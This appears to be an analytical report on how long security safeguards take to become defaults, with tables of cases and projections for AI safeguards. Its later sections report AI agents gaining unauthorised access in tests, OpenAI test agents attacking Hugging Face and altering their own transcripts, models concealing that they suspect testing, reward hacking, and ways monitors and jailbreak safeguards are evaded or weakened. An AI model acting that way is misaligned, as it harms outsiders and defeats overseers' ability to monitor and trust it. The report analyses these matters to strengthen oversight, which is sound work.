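The table covers twenty safeguards that vendors first offered as an option on a known date. "About" marks lags based on a starting year without a month. The last column gives the number of months until the safeguard became compulsory for all new and existing users, with no opt-out. A dash means that hasn't happened. Lags for open cases run to 5 December 2026.

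| Safeguard | Optional from | Default for new users | Lag in months | Months until compulsory for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm, no dependencies from other web addresses | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 | – |
| npm, no dependencies from Git | February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 | – |
| Claude Code, auto mode | March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 | – |
| PyTorch, restricted loading | October 2022 | January 2025 | 27 | – |
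| Facebook, HTTPS for the whole visit | January 2011 | July 2013 | 30 | Unclear |
| AWS, server metadata version 2 (Quick Start menu) | November 2019 | November 2023 | 48 | – |
| Chrome, asking before HTTP | 2022 | September 2026 | About 50 | – |
| PyPI, two-factor login | May 2019 | August 2023 | 51 | 56 |
| AWS, public access block for S3 storage | November 2018 | April 2023 | 53 | – |
| Microsoft, MFA for organisations | 2014 | October 2019 | About 60 | About 120, for managing Azure |
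| Office, macro block | March 2016 | July 2022 | 76 | – |
| npm, two-factor login for publishing | October 2017 | December 2025 | 98 | – |
| npm, no install scripts from dependencies | By January 2016 | July 2026 | At least 126 | – |
| Google Cloud, MFA (personal accounts) | 2011 | May 2025 | About 165 | – |
| AWS, MFA for root users | 2009 | May 2024 | About 180 | About 190 |
| npm, waiting period | February 2026 | Open | More than 9 | – |
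| Ray, login on clusters | November 2025 | Open | More than 12 | – |
| Claude Code, sandbox | October 2025 | Open | More than 13 | – |
| npm, trusted publishing | July 2025 | Open | More than 16 | – |
| PyPI, trusted publishing | April 2023 | Open | More than 43 | – |

The median lag for the fifteen finished cases is about 51 months. Adding the five open cases, using a statistical method that counts each for as long as it has been observable, raises the median only to about 53 months, because four of them are less than 18 months old.

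Other choices change the median slightly more. AWS's metadata service still accepts version 1 on some new servers, and treating it as an open case raises the median to about five years. Four safeguards had no optional stage: GitHub's block on downloading strangers' code, PyPI's signed attestations, PyPI's 14-day rule and Anthropic's weapons filter. Counting those as zero years lowers the median to about four. Snowflake's MFA and Azure's storage block are missing because the table has no starting date for them.

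Measuring the lag from the first public warning makes a much bigger difference. Seven of the finished cases have a datable warning: Office macros (1995), pickle files (2003), unencrypted web connections (2010, for both Facebook and Chrome), public S3 buckets (2013), server metadata (2014) and install scripts (2016). Their median lag is about four years from the option and more than ten years from the warning. PyTorch's lag goes from the shortest of the seven to the second longest because Python's manual warned against pickle before PyTorch existed.

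Lags may be getting shorter. Vendors introduced twelve of the twenty options before 2023, and none of those became a default within two years. Three of the eight introduced since then became defaults within five months, but two of those three belong to the same npm release. The sample may also be missing older options that became defaults within a few months, since they would have left little history to find.

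### Is four and a half years a pattern?

S3's public access block, version 2 of AWS's metadata service and PyPI's two-factor login all had lags of 48 to 53 months. Their similarity doesn't establish that a safeguard needs that long to mature.

The agreement depends partly on the dates chosen. The metadata service's lag is 40 months if measured to Amazon Linux 2023 and 48 if measured to the Quick Start menu. PyPI's lag is 51 months for new users and 56 for everyone.

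The three safeguards also became options within twelve months of each other, between November 2018 and November 2019, and defaults within seven months of each other in 2023. Any safeguards chosen for starting around 2019 and finishing in 2023 will have lags of about four years. npm's two-factor login started only a year before S3's block but took 98 months. The three vendors may have responded to the same change in opinion about security, which would explain why they acted in 2023 but would not show that safeguards naturally take four years to become defaults.

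### What made vendors act

After damaging incidents, vendors build safer options quickly but change defaults less reliably. AWS released version 2 of its metadata service four months after Capital One disclosed its breach, then took another four years to make it the default in the Quick Start menu. After the S3 leaks of 2017, AWS took about a year to offer an option that blocks public access, and more than five years to turn it on by default. After the ESLint attack of 2018, npm recommended two-factor login but did not require it. Microsoft loosened Word's macro settings in 2007, eight years after the Melissa virus.

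Snowflake and npm are better evidence for the effect of incidents. Snowflake changed its default about six months after the thefts from its customers. npm had declined for almost ten years to turn off install scripts, then did so ten months after the Shai-Hulud worm. But the order of events alone is weak evidence that the attacks caused these changes, because attacks are so common that nearly any change of default will follow one.

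Pressure from rivals that moved first has also had mixed results. The technology blogger Robert concluded that npm "did not lead, it caught up" with pnpm, which had already blocked install scripts. Yet Azure and Google Cloud protected their metadata services by default for years without AWS following. OpenAI's Codex isolates commands by default, and Claude Code still doesn't. Competition can also discourage safer defaults, as when Microsoft feared that rivals would describe Office as a product without macros.

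A rival that adopts a change shows that it is practical. When the CERT Coordination Center published its warning about npm in 2016, it knew of no practical solution. After pnpm's January 2025 release, npm could no longer justify delay on those grounds.

Easier compliance helped in several cases by removing an objection to the change, but someone still had to change the setting. Let's Encrypt made certificates free, and precompiled packages removed much of the need for install scripts. But Chrome waited about six years after HTTPS use had levelled off to change its default. On AWS, Datadog found many servers that were ready for version 2 of the instance metadata service but still accepted version 1.

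Nearly every vendor in the table had sole control of its platform, so that control can't explain the differences between them. Microsoft, for example, owned Word throughout the 26 years in which its macro settings were changing. Control helps most when the change requires no work from users. Anthropic could turn on its weapons filter overnight, whereas Snowflake, which also runs its own servers, had to wait for customers to rewrite their programs.

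The best evidence that usage data can shorten the lag is PyPI's 14-day rule, which stalled in 2024 but was adopted in 2026 after the developers counted the projects it would affect and found few. However, the 2026 discussion also followed two attacks, which may have contributed. npm is a counterexample because it kept running install scripts for five years after researchers reported that few packages had them. Data probably has more effect when the people who control the default collect it to make a decision.

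Advance warnings help more to prevent a change from being reversed than to make it happen sooner. npm and PyTorch both warned users in earlier versions, and neither had to withdraw its change. Microsoft had to pause its macro block partly because its instructions were unclear. However, Snowflake postponed its deadline twice despite giving customers about a year's notice.

It is hard to test whether laws shorten the lag because none of the fifteen finished cases appears to have followed a legal deadline. The UK's ban on shared factory passwords took effect 17 months after Parliament passed it, well below the median lag, but that figure excludes the time before the law passed.

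These causes often occur together. By July 2026, npm had suffered repeated attacks, pnpm had shown that blocking scripts was practical, few packages still needed scripts, and npm had built an approval list and warned its users. Twenty cases are too few to separate the effects of seven possible causes.

The most consistent difference between short and long lags is how much work the change requires of users. The three shortest lags involved rarely used features or, for auto mode, fewer interruptions. Most of the longest involved MFA, which changes how people log in and stops some programs from logging in. S3 is an exception. New buckets were already private, so blocking public access by default would have inconvenienced few of their owners, but AWS still took 53 months to do it.

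### Who pays for a weak default

Economists attribute delays that continue after the technical problems are solved to weak incentives. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge security researcher Anderson compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud, because being liable gave them a reason to spend the money well.

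Anderson concludes that trouble is likely when the people who could protect a system aren't the people who suffer if it fails. Many of the defaults in the table fit that description, because the vendor chooses the setting while customers, or the customers' own customers, lose the data. *Information Security Economics*, a later survey, describes Camp and Wolfram's proposal from 2000 to make people pay for insecure computers through tradable credits, as some governments do with carbon emissions.

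The same theory explains why products start with weak defaults. A new platform becomes more valuable as more developers write software for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson therefore considers it rational for a company to release an insecure product quickly and fix it in a later version, even though users bear much of the cost.

A vendor has a reason to delay a stricter default both early on, when it needs to attract developers, and later, when its existing customers depend on the weak setting. This is why a fall in the cost of compliance or a change in who bears the losses can do so much to shorten the delay.

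### Safeguards that need company

Some safeguards help very little until many people use them. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) gives the example of signed email. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned message that claims to be from Alice. If everyone signed their email, he could safely reject it. As long as many honest people don't, rejecting unsigned messages would also block their mail, so he accepts the message and gains almost nothing from signatures.

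In one version of their model, everyone has the same cost *c* of adopting a safeguard and would gain *M* from it if everybody adopted. If a share *x* of people has adopted, each adopter's benefit is

*B*(*x*) = ln(1 + (e^*M* − 1)*x*)

Another person gains from joining only if *B*(*x*) is greater than *c*. Solving for *x* gives the tipping point:

*x* > (e^*c* − 1)/(e^*M* − 1)

With *M* = 3 and *c* = 2, adoption sustains itself only after 33% of people have joined. Halving the cost, *c*, to 1 lowers this tipping point to 9%, which cuts the number of early adopters needed by almost three-quarters. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why making a safeguard cheaper can do more than persuading a few more people to use an expensive one.

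Ozment and Schechter compare three protocols, including SSH and IPsec. SSH, which lets administrators control a distant computer over an encrypted connection, spread easily because its commands resembled the ones it replaced and a company could get nearly the full benefit by using it only internally. IPsec, which can encrypt any internet traffic, remained mostly a tool for connecting employees to their company's network because managing the keys was expensive.

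HTTPS was an intermediate case. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it, but this did not lead other sites to adopt it. In 2006, a certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and there were fewer than 300,000 certificates, compared with 40 million registered .com names alone. Free certificates and browser warnings later brought HTTPS much closer to its tipping point than the card companies' rule had.

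By this model, Google had a good reason to delay while most sites lacked HTTPS. Slow adoption by others doesn't justify AWS's delay with S3, or a vendor's delay with any similar safeguard, because a public access block protects a company's files whether or not any other company uses it.

### Medicine's 17 years

A lag of about 53 months can't be judged short by comparing it with the 17 years that medical evidence supposedly takes to reach patients. The medical figure is also weak, since Morris and colleagues found that the studies behind it measured different things.

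Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, traced the popularity of the 17-year figure to a 2000 paper by Balas and Boren. The three researchers examined 135 English-language articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cited the paper, and 77 repeated the figure. Balas and Boren's own analysis gave 15.6 years for a proven treatment or test to reach 50% use, based on an average rise of 3.2 percentage points a year across nine clinical areas.

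Medicine's 17 years run from a landmark study to the point when half of eligible patients benefit. The closest equivalent in the table is version 2 of AWS's metadata service, which about half of the servers in Datadog's sample enforced in 2025. That was about six years after AWS released it and eleven years after a researcher publicly demonstrated the weakness. On this similar measure, cloud security was still faster than medicine, but the difference was much smaller than that between 53 months and 17 years.

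Newer medical figures also vary. *So what?*, an article on the impact of this kind of research, cites a study of five cancer-control measures that took from 13 years (advice to quit smoking) to 21 years (mammography), averaging 15. Much shorter times proved possible during the pandemic, and *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines what it would take to get from research to a vaccine in 17 months.

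Thomson and colleagues also point out that nobody has established the best pace of adoption. Fast adoption suits low-risk measures with strong evidence. During the pandemic, however, some doctors rushed to prescribe ivermectin without mature evidence for it. Some security advice has also spread before anyone had tested it.

### Forced password changes

In 1985 the US Defense Department advised its computer managers to make users change their passwords at least once a year. In *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline*, Brand and Makey (1985) reasoned that the longer someone uses a password, the more chances a thief has to learn it. Changing the password would lock out an undetected thief.

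The guideline also recommended that computers generate the passwords. Stealing one random password would reveal nothing about the next. Most organisations later let people choose their own passwords but kept expiry dates, often shortening the period to three months or less. ACM Queue describes the 1985 guideline as the basis for most current password rules.

The monthly version may have had an even weaker basis. *Security Myths and Passwords* (2006) traces it, as far as its author could tell, to defence contractors' rough calculation of how long a mainframe would take to try every possible password.

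Changing passwords helps little against that kind of guessing. Suppose an attacker needs exactly a year to try every password. If the user never changes it, the attacker is certain to succeed within the year. If the user picks a new random password every three months, the attacker has a one-in-four chance in each period, so the chance of at least one success in the year is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%. Monthly changes lower it only to 65%. Adding one character to the password would help far more, because it multiplies the number of possibilities.

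Expiry might still lock out a thief who already has the password. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) was the first large-scale study of this, 25 years after the guideline. It covered more than 7,700 closed accounts at a university that had required a new password every three months. Many users had made small, predictable changes, such as replacing "tar!heel1" with "tar!heel2".

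With an old password and a stolen copy of the scrambled password file, the researchers could find a later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. In 17% of accounts, they needed fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to try on an ordinary login page.

These percentages may be too high for users in general, because the researchers first had to crack the old passwords, which excluded accounts with very strong ones. They also had no comparable accounts without expiry, so they couldn't tell whether the rule made people choose weaker passwords in the first place. Six years later, the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2016), noted that there was still no controlled study of this, though surveys suggested that it did. But even if the true percentages were half as large, expiry would fail against many of the thieves it was meant to stop.

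Official advice changed slowly. NIST, the US standards agency, advised against routine password changes in 2017. Microsoft dropped password expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. Microsoft's Aaron Margosis argued that a company with evidence of a stolen password should act at once rather than wait for it to expire, SecurityWeek reports. Germany's information security office followed in 2020, according to *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023). NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) turned the advice into a prohibition, but still required a change after evidence of a compromise.

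NIST therefore took 32 years to advise against the practice and 40 to forbid it in its guidelines. Zhang and colleagues had published their measurements only seven years before NIST advised against it. Withdrawing this bad safeguard took longer than introducing any of the good ones in the table, partly because auditors had come to expect it and company policies required it.

### Public key pinning

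Public key pinning was sound in principle but too easy to get wrong. Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any site. An attacker who tricks or hacks one authority can therefore get a certificate for someone else's site and impersonate it. Pinning let a site's owner send visitors' browsers a list of acceptable keys, and those browsers would refuse every other key for a period the owner chose, often weeks or months.

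Owners risked locking out their own visitors. If an owner lost the listed keys, returning visitors' browsers refused to connect until the period ended, so the owner couldn't send them a corrected list. An intruder who briefly controlled a site's server could deliberately cause the same lockout by pinning keys that only the intruder had.

Pinning became an internet standard in 2015, and Chrome and Firefox supported it, but few sites adopted it. Google announced in 2017 that it would remove the feature, and did so in Chrome 72 in January 2019. Firefox dropped it a year later. Google preferred Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which site owners can look for certificates they didn't request. An impostor's certificate shows up in the logs only after an authority has issued it, so they offer weaker protection in the first hours of an attack. But site owners don't have to manage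 a list of keys in which a mistake could lock everyone out.

Browser makers never made pinning a default. If they had required every site to use it in 2015, many more site owners would have made the same mistakes. Keeping it optional limited the damage to the few sites that tried it.

### What earlier trials would have revealed

A modest trial could have exposed the main weakness of password expiry decades sooner. An employer could have chosen half of its staff at random, made them change their passwords every three months, and compared the two groups. The first predictable replacements would have appeared after three months. The trial would also have shown whether people who expect to change a password choose a weaker one, which Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine. It would have been less useful for measuring how many real intruders expiry locks out, since few employers know how many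 intruders they have.

Pinning would have needed a larger trial because lockouts were rare but severe. Suppose 1% of site owners would lock out their visitors within a year. In a year-long trial with 300 sites, the chance of seeing no lockouts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the trial would need about 3,000 sites to be equally reliable. Even then, it wouldn't show how an intruder might abuse the feature, so the designers would also need people to try abusing it.

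A trial can also mislead if its users differ from those the change will affect. Microsoft tested its macro block on preview users for almost three months in 2022, but the complaints that stopped the rollout came after the block reached the main release channel. Preview users may have been less likely to depend on macros in shared company files. Google's test of the HTTP warning on a small share of Chrome users and PyPI's count of past uploads gave better evidence because they measured ordinary use.

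Such tests help separate useful delays from idle ones. Chrome's wait was useful while many sites still lacked HTTPS, and PyTorch used part of its 27 months to prepare users. By contrast, in 2016 npm had David Bruant's plan for a year of testing, but it took another ten years to offer selective approval.

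## What the lag implies for AI safeguards published now

If a safeguard published in December 2026 takes 51 months, the median for the finished cases in the table, it will become a default in March 2031. Frontier developers could turn on some safeguards much sooner because they run their models on their own servers. Other safeguards depend on customers' software or on models that people have already downloaded, so they could take as long as the cloud and package defaults did.

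### Three forecasts

Frontier developers can act quickly when they don't need anyone else's help. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes improvements the company made to containment and monitoring over the previous month.

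A new model can also bring a stronger safeguard to all its users at once. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) are "cautiously optimistic" that methods for controlling AI agents can keep pace with what the agents can do, provided that companies and governments invest in those methods and adopt the right policies.

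But Kapoor and Narayanan also give evidence that AI companies can be slow to adopt known safeguards. They write that known methods would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that they themselves had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) similarly argues that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the recent testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

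*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before its test agents broke into Hugging Face. The system wasn't running at the time. OpenAI controlled the servers and could have monitored its own test agents without breaking any customer's software, so central control made a fast change possible but didn't ensure it.

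As with other software, safeguards outside the developer's servers don't reach existing customers until those customers change their systems. A company that keeps using an older model doesn't get the new one's stronger refusals. Companies that built programs around long-lived AI keys have to change those programs before they can turn the keys off.

A third view is that calendar time is a misleading measure of the lag because AI changes so much before a known safeguard becomes an enforced default. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee its actions and how companies allocate computing power. It makes no forecast about defaults. But if AI is speeding up its own development, a four-month delay in 2027 could matter more than a four-year delay did in 2010.

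A safeguard can also become weaker before it becomes a default. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads written reasoning could therefore miss more by the time every developer uses one. Other safeguards may become less necessary. In the CaMeL tests, newer models resisted nearly all the fixed attacks without CaMeL.

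The optimistic forecast seems right for filters and monitors on a developer's own servers, once the developer decides to use them, while the pessimistic one is better for safeguards that require customers to rewrite software. The argument about calendar time is compatible with both forecasts, because it is about how much harm can happen during a delay rather than how long the delay will be.

### A worked projection

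Suppose that in December 2026 a research group publishes a safeguard that limits which websites a coding agent can contact. The table shows projections of when the safeguard would become the default for new users. Except where stated, the projections assume that vendors offer it as an option immediately.

| Assumption | Lag | Projected default |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as Anthropic's weapons filter, counted from publication | 4 months | April 2027 |
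| Median of the finished cases | 51 months | March 2031 |
| Median including open cases | 53 months | May 2031 |
| Vendors take a year to build the option, followed by the median lag | 63 months | March 2032 |
| As slow as npm's block on install scripts | At least 126 months | June 2037 or later |

Choosing a different comparison moves the date by more than ten years, while including open cases moves it by only two months. The date therefore depends mostly on whether the safeguard is more like a filter on one company's servers or a change that could break other people's projects. A limit on an agent's network access resembles both, because the vendor can switch it on in an update but some users' tools will stop working.

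The April 2027 date is optimistic even for a hosted safeguard. Anthropic had promised stronger protections twenty months before it turned on the weapons filter, and it designed the filter itself. A vendor that reads about someone else's method also has to decide whether to trust it before adopting it.

The March 2031 date is also less precise than it looks. The middle half of the finished cases had lags of 27 to 98 months, which would put the default between March 2029 and February 2035.

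Using only recent cases doesn't solve this. Of the eight options that vendors introduced since the start of 2023, three became defaults within five months. At that pace, the new safeguard would become a default by May 2027. The other five are still off by default, the newest after more than 9 months and the oldest after more than 43. The median is therefore more than nine months, which puts the projected date after September 2027, but nobody can yet tell how long after.

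Existing users may have to wait longer still. If the safeguard became the default in March 2031 and half of the remaining unprotected installations gained it each year, 95% would have it by mid-2035. At 20% a year, reaching 95% would take until 2044. A self-updating agent could deliver the safeguard to nearly everyone within weeks, but only if the vendor also changes the setting for existing users.

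### How much AI changes during one lag

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the Preview version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later version succeeded in six. The later version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

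The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December both models had solved the institute's hardest network in every completed run. This network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

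Those two announcements were about eight months apart. A lag of 51 months is about six times as long, and npm's lag of 126 months is nearly sixteen times as long. Even the year of testing that David Bruant proposed for npm's install scripts in 2016 would be longer than the gap between the announcements.

The comparison is only a rough guide because the models had their safeguards turned off, nobody was defending the hardest network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The networks also differ in kind, so the results can't show by what factor the models improved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same test for successive models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges (15%), and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%).

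Datadog found that the median number of serious known vulnerabilities per cloud service quadrupled to 16 in nine months. At that pace, it would reach about 41,000 after another 51 months. The services Datadog studied use an average of 149 software libraries, so the pace almost certainly can't last that long.

The rise mostly reflects discovery, because Datadog counts flaws that someone has found and reported but the service's owner hasn't fixed. Many of them existed before February. Finding them helps owners as well as attackers, but owners now have far more to fix. A default that limits the damage from an unfixed flaw, such as version 2 of Amazon's metadata service, therefore matters more than it did a year ago.

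Faster progress makes a long wait more harmful, especially if the vendor isn't using the time to test anything. But it doesn't justify turning on every new safeguard immediately, as forced password changes showed.

### Who would have to act

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among developers, companies that offer agents to users, tool providers, outside services that agents contact, and users. The table sorts some current proposals in a similar way.

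| Proposal | Who must act | What could break or suffer | How well it is shown to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor written reasoning | Frontier developer | Users' privacy | Useful now, but may weaken with newer models |
| Monitor a model's internal activity | Frontier developer | Users' privacy, and legitimate work if false alarms block it | Promising, but not reliable enough to be the main defence |
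| Refuse or filter hacking requests | Frontier developer | Legitimate security work | Large improvement in OpenAI's own tests |
| Restrict an agent's files and network access | The agent's vendor or the company using it | Tools that need a blocked file or site | Well established, but can't prevent misuse of permitted access |
| Replace long-lived AI keys | Cloud provider and customers | Programs that store a key | Well established |
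| Grant permissions for one task at a time | Agent vendors and tool providers | Recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day | Still a research question |
| Mark web content intended for AI agents | Websites and standards bodies | Little | Still a proposal |

Developers could start with their own internal agents. Monitoring and isolating these agents wouldn't break any customer's software, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that such agents can harm outsiders. Vendors have little reason to wait for more evidence before restricting network access or replacing long-lived keys. The remaining obstacle is compatibility with existing setups, so a vendor can start with new customers.

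Marking web content will probably take much longer. As with signed email, websites gain little from adding the marks until agents check for them, and developers gain little from making agents check until many websites have the marks.

Monitoring is harder to classify because the evidence is changing quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops. A developer that makes one of them a default should therefore retest it with each new model.

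### Reading a model's internal activity

One way to monitor a model that doesn't write out all its reasoning is to examine the numbers it calculates while working, called activations. People can't read these numbers directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate them into text with two further models, both of which start as copies of the original:

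1. The first copy receives a set of activations and writes a description of them.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations.
3. Training rewards the two copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

If the description left out something important, the second copy would have trouble reconstructing the numbers. The method doesn't directly reward the first copy for writing a true or readable description, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they used these translations to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

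Simpler monitors each look for one kind of behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded instead of doing the task. Anthropic's weapons filter uses a similar probe.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why written records aren't enough. According to Henry, METR's investigators found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small alterations. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the activations of the main model involved. METR couldn't send it questions afterwards.

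On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that translating internal activity into text was proving practical and that such tools were becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published their method only seven months earlier, which supports the forecast that hosted safeguards can arrive quickly. But Anthropic doesn't yet consider the monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

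Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose 100 of a million actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of harmless actions. It would catch 90 harmful actions and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 112 would be real. Blocking every flagged action would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Developers could still turn such a monitor on by default to record suspicious actions and send the most serious ones to a second check.

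### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its developer can't update existing copies, and a determined user can turn off even a safeguard that was on from the first day. The lag before a safeguard becomes a default therefore matters much less for these models.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI.

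GLM-5.3 is also nearly as good at some kinds of hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had chosen not to release publicly. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $1,200.

Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This head start lasted about five months, until Anthropic found similar abilities in GLM-5.3. Restricting a hosted model can therefore be valuable even if it works only temporarily, but a safeguard that takes 51 months to become a default would arrive almost four years after such a head start ended.

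Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that providers of hosted models should make the models' hacking abilities widely available to defenders, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safety training removed. This argument is strongest against refusals that prevent people from testing their own systems. It is weaker against monitoring, which Saxe supports, and against filters that stop people who lack the skill to modify an open-weight model.

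Developers of open-weight models can try to remove dangerous knowledge before release, a technique called unlearning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it. If the knowledge is still in the model, someone may find a way to recover it. Other companies that host an open-weight model can add filters, but those don't protect against someone who runs a private copy.

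Protection against private copies therefore has to come mainly from the systems that attackers target. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the December test results. Older safeguards such as multi-factor login, blocked install scripts and short-lived credentials work regardless of which model an attacker uses. None of these is an AI safeguard, but AI has made delays in turning them on more dangerous.

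### What publishers can do to shorten the lag

People who publish a safeguard can give vendors less reason to wait by doing some of the work themselves. Measuring what the safeguard would break is probably the most useful step, as it was for PyPI's 14-day rule. For the limit on a coding agent's network access, the publisher could report how many ordinary sessions contact sites outside the approved list, how many of those connections are necessary and which sites they involve. If a few package registries account for most of the connections, the vendor could approve those registries in advance.

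A trial mode makes this data easier to collect. It records what the safeguard would have blocked but lets everything through. Users can then add the exceptions they need before blocking begins, as npm users could before version 12. The trial should include ordinary users as well as volunteers, since Microsoft didn't learn from its preview users how many companies relied on macros in shared files.

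The publisher can also propose a date and say what would justify missing it. For the network limit, a schedule might look like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The vendor offers a trial mode that only records connections |
| April 2027 | The publisher and vendor release the results and a list of common exceptions |
| July 2027 | The limit becomes the default for new users, unless more than 1% of sessions would lose a necessary connection |
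| January 2028 | The vendor turns it on for existing users, who can still approve exceptions |

Under this schedule, the safeguard would become the default seven months after publication instead of 51. The 1% limit is arbitrary, but agreeing on a number in advance would make it harder for the vendor to postpone the change because of a few loud complaints. It would also give the vendor a good reason to stop if the safeguard were much more disruptive than expected.

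Vendors can meet published dates when they can do the work themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the target date was 1 January 2027 and the company finished on 6 October. That work required no changes from customers, so Snowflake's repeated postponements are a better warning for safeguards that need customers' help.

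Outside researchers can't make a vendor commit to a date, but they can make its work easier by publishing usable software. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and ready-made versions for popular open-weight models, so other developers don't have to start from the paper alone. Kapoor and Narayanan list three areas that need investment: turning known control methods into usable tools, new research, and changes within companies so that people use the tools.

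Publishers should also include a test that vendors can repeat on each new model, and state the minimum score below which vendors should replace or withdraw the safeguard. Without such a test, a vendor might keep using a monitor for years after models have learned to get around it.
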